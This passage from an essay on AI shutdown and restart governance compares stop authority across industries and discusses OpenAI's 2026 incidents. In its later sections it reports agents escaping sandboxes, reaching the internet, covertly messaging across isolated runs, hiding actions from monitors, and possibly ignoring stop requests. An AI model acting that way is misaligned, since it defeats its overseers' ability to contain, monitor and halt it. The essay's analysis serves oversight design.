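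The remedy is a second way to stop the system that shares as little as possible with the first, such as a switch in the data centre that staff can operate after a phone call. If the second route worked 90% of the time and failed independently of the login system and the operators, the one-person stop would be unavailable about 0.2% of the time, roughly as often as before. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a cutoff at a single site is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks a global cutoff would be almost impossible.

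### Who can stop work in other industries

The operator at the controls of an American nuclear power reactor may shut it down without asking a manager. But if the reactor has exceeded one of its safety limits, US regulations forbid the company to restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees.

A 2013 US rule requires offshore oil companies to give everyone on a platform "stop-work authority". Anyone who sees an imminent danger can stop the job, and the people doing it must comply at once. Only one named person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform can decide that the danger has passed, and the decision must be in writing.

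The right to stop a system doesn't help if people are unwilling to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority under company policy before the 2010 explosion. Federal investigators concluded that the crew's failure to stop after several warnings contributed to the disaster.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line without fear of punishment. In practice, the first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts similarly gives a person a short time to clear the problem, and the default is to stop.

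Some cryptocurrency projects have software that sets different rules for stopping and restarting. Compound, a lending service, has a "pause guardian" that can suspend new deposits and borrowing but cannot lift the suspension. Lifting it takes a vote by the holders of Compound's voting tokens, followed by a two-day wait. The guardian also cannot stop people from withdrawing their money or repaying a loan, which limits the harm if someone misuses the pause.

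All these industries make stopping easier than restarting, though they differ in how many people can stop the work. They are weaker evidence that any one person should be able to stop an AI system. A reactor operator has instruments with known limits, while someone who gets an alert about an AI agent may have to read a long transcript to tell whether anything is wrong. Letting anyone stop work also suits a platform, where each job is local, better than a service with millions of users.

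### Training, identity checks and reprisals

Licensed reactor operators in the US take an operating test every year and practise emergencies on a simulator. An AI company could halt a real but unimportant job at an unannounced time each month and record how long the halt took. This would test the controls as well as the people. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that has neither used its stop nor tested it with an independent observer present should admit this. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since a company whose managers listen to early objections may rarely need to use its stop.

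Operators also need to know what counts as a reason to stop. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work if they haven't settled their policies in advance.

Checking an operator's identity takes time and can fail. Someone woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. may mistype a password or have a flat battery in the phone that receives the login code. If 10% of login attempts fail, the chance that each operator can act within five minutes drops from 0.7 to 0.63. The availability of the one-person stop falls only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%, but that of the three-person stop falls from 83.7% to 73.3%.

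Stopping the system needs an identity check that is hard to fake but easy to pass under stress. A small physical key that can only stop the system and works even when the main login system is down would be better than a long password. The company can demand more proof before a restart, when nobody is in a hurry and an impostor could do more harm.

The last obstacle is fear. An operator who halts an expensive training run for a false alarm may expect a worse performance review, even if nobody openly punishes them. The US offshore rule grants the right to stop work "without fear of reprisal". Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest telling an independent supervisor who raised an objection but keeping the name out of the public record, so that junior staff can object safely. They also suggest that reviewers judge a decision by the evidence behind it, whatever the outcome. They compare an organisation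 that judges only outcomes to a surgeon who keeps their death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

The law protects AI staff less fully. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. Halting a system is different from reporting a risk, so an AI company that wants its operators to use the stop should promise in writing not to retaliate against them for using it.

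### Managers and their incentives

Senior managers know more than an operator does about who depends on a system and what losses a halt would cause, but they also have a reason to keep it running. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is easy to build, because a shutdown loses them money and helps their competitors.

The break-even formula shows how large this effect could be. In the earlier example, stopping at once was right if the alarm had more than a 7.4% chance of being true. If only a fifth of the harm fell on the company, a manager who counted only the company's losses would put the harm at $100,000 an hour instead of $500,000, and would wait until the chance reached 28.6%. Much of the harm from AI agents falls on outsiders. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more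 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Managers sometimes stop expensive work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that new safeguards after the July attack brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams and expects them to apply the 30-minute rule. The post doesn't explain whether one team can order the pause if the other two object. Unless one team can, the research team could delay a stop by continuing to argue that the alarm might be false.

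OpenAI has proposed a clearer rule for approving training runs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's September guidelines, describes a review by senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, who can each veto a run. This is a one-person rule for managers, but it applies to decisions to start or continue a run, when there is time for a review. For emergencies, the guidelines instead require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. That wouldn't have been enough on 20 September, when someone acknowledged the alert after three minutes and the run continued for hours.

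### When a government holds the switch

Two American bills from 2026 divide the power to stop an AI system differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Developers of advanced AI would have to maintain the ability to carry out such an order. Hall reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the emergency switch with the companies, according to Stan. Senator Rand Paul blocked it when Kennedy introduced it in September.

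California's order of 18 September is the only one of the three that has taken effect. It directs state officials to work towards building a kill switch and to check it regularly, but it does not give them the power to use it.

Press accounts of these measures are clearer about who could order a stop than about the trigger, the deadline or any later review. "Dangerous" is a hard trigger to apply in a hurry. OpenAI's agent in September reached the internet from its training environment but seems to have harmed almost nobody, so officials could have argued for days about whether it was dangerous. A trigger that people can observe, such as an agent reaching a network it was supposed to stay off, would be quicker to apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to choose a threshold during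 a panic.

A government is a poor substitute for an operator in the first few hours because it can act only after it learns of the problem. OpenAI published its report on the 20 September incident five days later. If officials had first heard of the incident then, their order would have come long after staff had ended the run. Even if the company had called them at once, they would have needed time to understand the alert.

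A government's power to stop a system is more useful when a company refuses to stop, or when a halt needs several companies to act together. A government doesn't lose market share when a system shuts down, and it can give orders to data centres as well as the developer. But officials may have political reasons to shut a company down, and a broad order can cut off people it wasn't aimed at, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone to comply with an order about foreign nationals. A sensible arrangement would have the company obey first and let a court hear its objections within days, while the system stays off.

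Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stronger form of control to Hall. Each chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if none arrived. This would work even if nobody could reach the company, but it would make every chip depend on one messaging service. If that service worked 99.9% of the time, all the chips would shut down together for a total of nearly nine hours a year. An attacker could also cause a worldwide outage by blocking the messages.

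### Stopping a system without its consent

Developers train their models to accept a stop. In its January 2026 constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop. Claude may express disagreement but should not ignore the request or try to undermine it. Anthropic reasons that such requests rarely do harm and that the ability to make them is an important safeguard. More generally, it wants Claude to prioritize human oversight for now, because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody, including the model, has noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Microsoft AI published a draft code in September with a similar rule against resisting correction or shutdown.

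This training is useful because a cooperative agent can finish writing a file, report what it was doing and hand over its work. But the stop shouldn't depend on the training, which exists partly because a model's values might be wrong. A model with the wrong values may also disregard a request to stop. Tests offer limited reassurance because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

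Large numbers of agents make even rare failures likely. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If each agent had a 99.9% chance of obeying a request to stop, we would expect about ten to carry on. The word "genuine" in Anthropic's constitution also requires the model to judge who sent the request. If it judges wrongly, it may ignore its real operator or let a stranger switch it off.

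A stop outside the model avoids both problems. OpenAI's Control Room, which halts the company's research models within 35 seconds, works in the infrastructure that runs the models and produces their output. As 日本時事新聞 explains, it therefore works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into their own program, and whether or not the model cooperates. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because computers briefly store a copy of their permission to run the model. OpenAI is working to eliminate it.

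Both safeguards leave open who uses them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a rule forbidding a model to resist shutdown doesn't settle who controls the switch or who is accountable for a failure to use it.

### The restart gate

A restart gate is the checks and waiting period that must be complete before a stopped system runs again. Restarting can do serious harm if the fault is still there, so it should go through a waiting period like any other consequential action.

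Waiting is also much cheaper once the system is off. In the running example, a faulty system does $500,000 of harm an hour, while a halted one costs $40,000 an hour in downtime. If the alarm is true, deliberating before the stop costs 12.5 times as much as deliberating after it. The same reasoning favours requiring a quorum for restarts. If the company can't reach three operators straight away, another five minutes of searching costs about $3,300 when the system is off, compared with about $42,000 when a faulty system is running.

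Restarting too early can bring the problem back. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's account of how OpenAI's agents behaved between May and July 2026. The agents used an internal service to leave messages for each other across runs that should have stayed separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the messages, but within days of evaluations restarting, the agents set up a new message board. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

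The model of the best wait can also be used to estimate how long to wait before a restart. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a repair has missed the fault, and that restarting in that case would do $5 million of harm. Reviewers have a detection rate of 0.1 per hour, so they take ten hours on average to find a remaining fault. If downtime costs $40,000 an hour, the best wait is ln(2.5)/0.1, or about 9.2 hours, for a net gain of about $233,000 over restarting immediately. If downtime cost more than $100,000 an hour, the best wait would be zero. This is a reason to build a fallback that makes downtime cheaper, as well as to find faults faster.

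A slow restart makes people more reluctant to stop a system. At $40,000 an hour, a compulsory 24-hour wait after every stop would raise the cost of a needless stop from $100,000 to $1,060,000. An operator would then be right to stop at once only if the alarm had at least a 46% chance of being true, compared with 7.4% before. A company that imposed the same long wait after every stop would therefore lose much of the benefit of letting operators stop quickly.

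The requirements for restarting a stopped system should depend on what people find when they investigate the alarm. If two people who had no part in the run can show that the alarm was false, the system could restart within minutes. If the fault was real, or nobody can explain the alarm, the full checks and the waiting period should apply. The person whose deadline depends on the run shouldn't decide which case it is.

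### OpenAI's two restarts

OpenAI has gone through this process twice. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs individually, prioritizing safety research. As of 18 August, many jobs were still on hold, including its largest planned training run.

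Restarting in stages limits the harm if the checks have missed something. On 20 September an agent reached the internet through a gap in the settings of the system that matches website names to addresses. The August checks may have missed that gap, or someone may have introduced it afterwards. Either way, a job that had passed through a restart gate was less well contained than OpenAI believed.

The pause that followed lasted until 1 October. In that time, OpenAI cut off internet access for training and added two independent layers of blocking. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines (sealed-off simulated computers), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Reuters reports that OpenAI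 fixed the flaws before training resumed. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The flaw could let attackers run their own code.

These tests were demanding, and finding so many flaws is better evidence than finding none, but they can't prove that no other route exists. The testers were also OpenAI's own models, so if they shared a fault with the model in training, they might miss or not report some of the routes it would use.

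It is less clear who checks the result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which contains the veto for senior leaders, came out on 28 September, three days before the restart. Under these guidelines, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and all affected runs pause if a new flaw could invalidate the safety case. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. 日本時事新聞 adds that an internal safety group may review each stage of a model's development and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

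All of these reviewers except perhaps the auditors belong to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it. There is less evidence from outside. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported on their earlier trial review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that they had not verified this. Their review covered monitoring, so it can't show whether the new barriers to the internet were good enough for training to resume.

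OpenAI described the restart publicly three weeks after it happened, too late for outsiders to object beforehand. Publishing the conditions before a restart, without the technical details that would help an attacker, would let them object in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish criticism, but cannot stop anything. An independent reviewer who could refuse a restart would have a power closer to that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because the system would already be off, the reviewer could take time to decide carefully.
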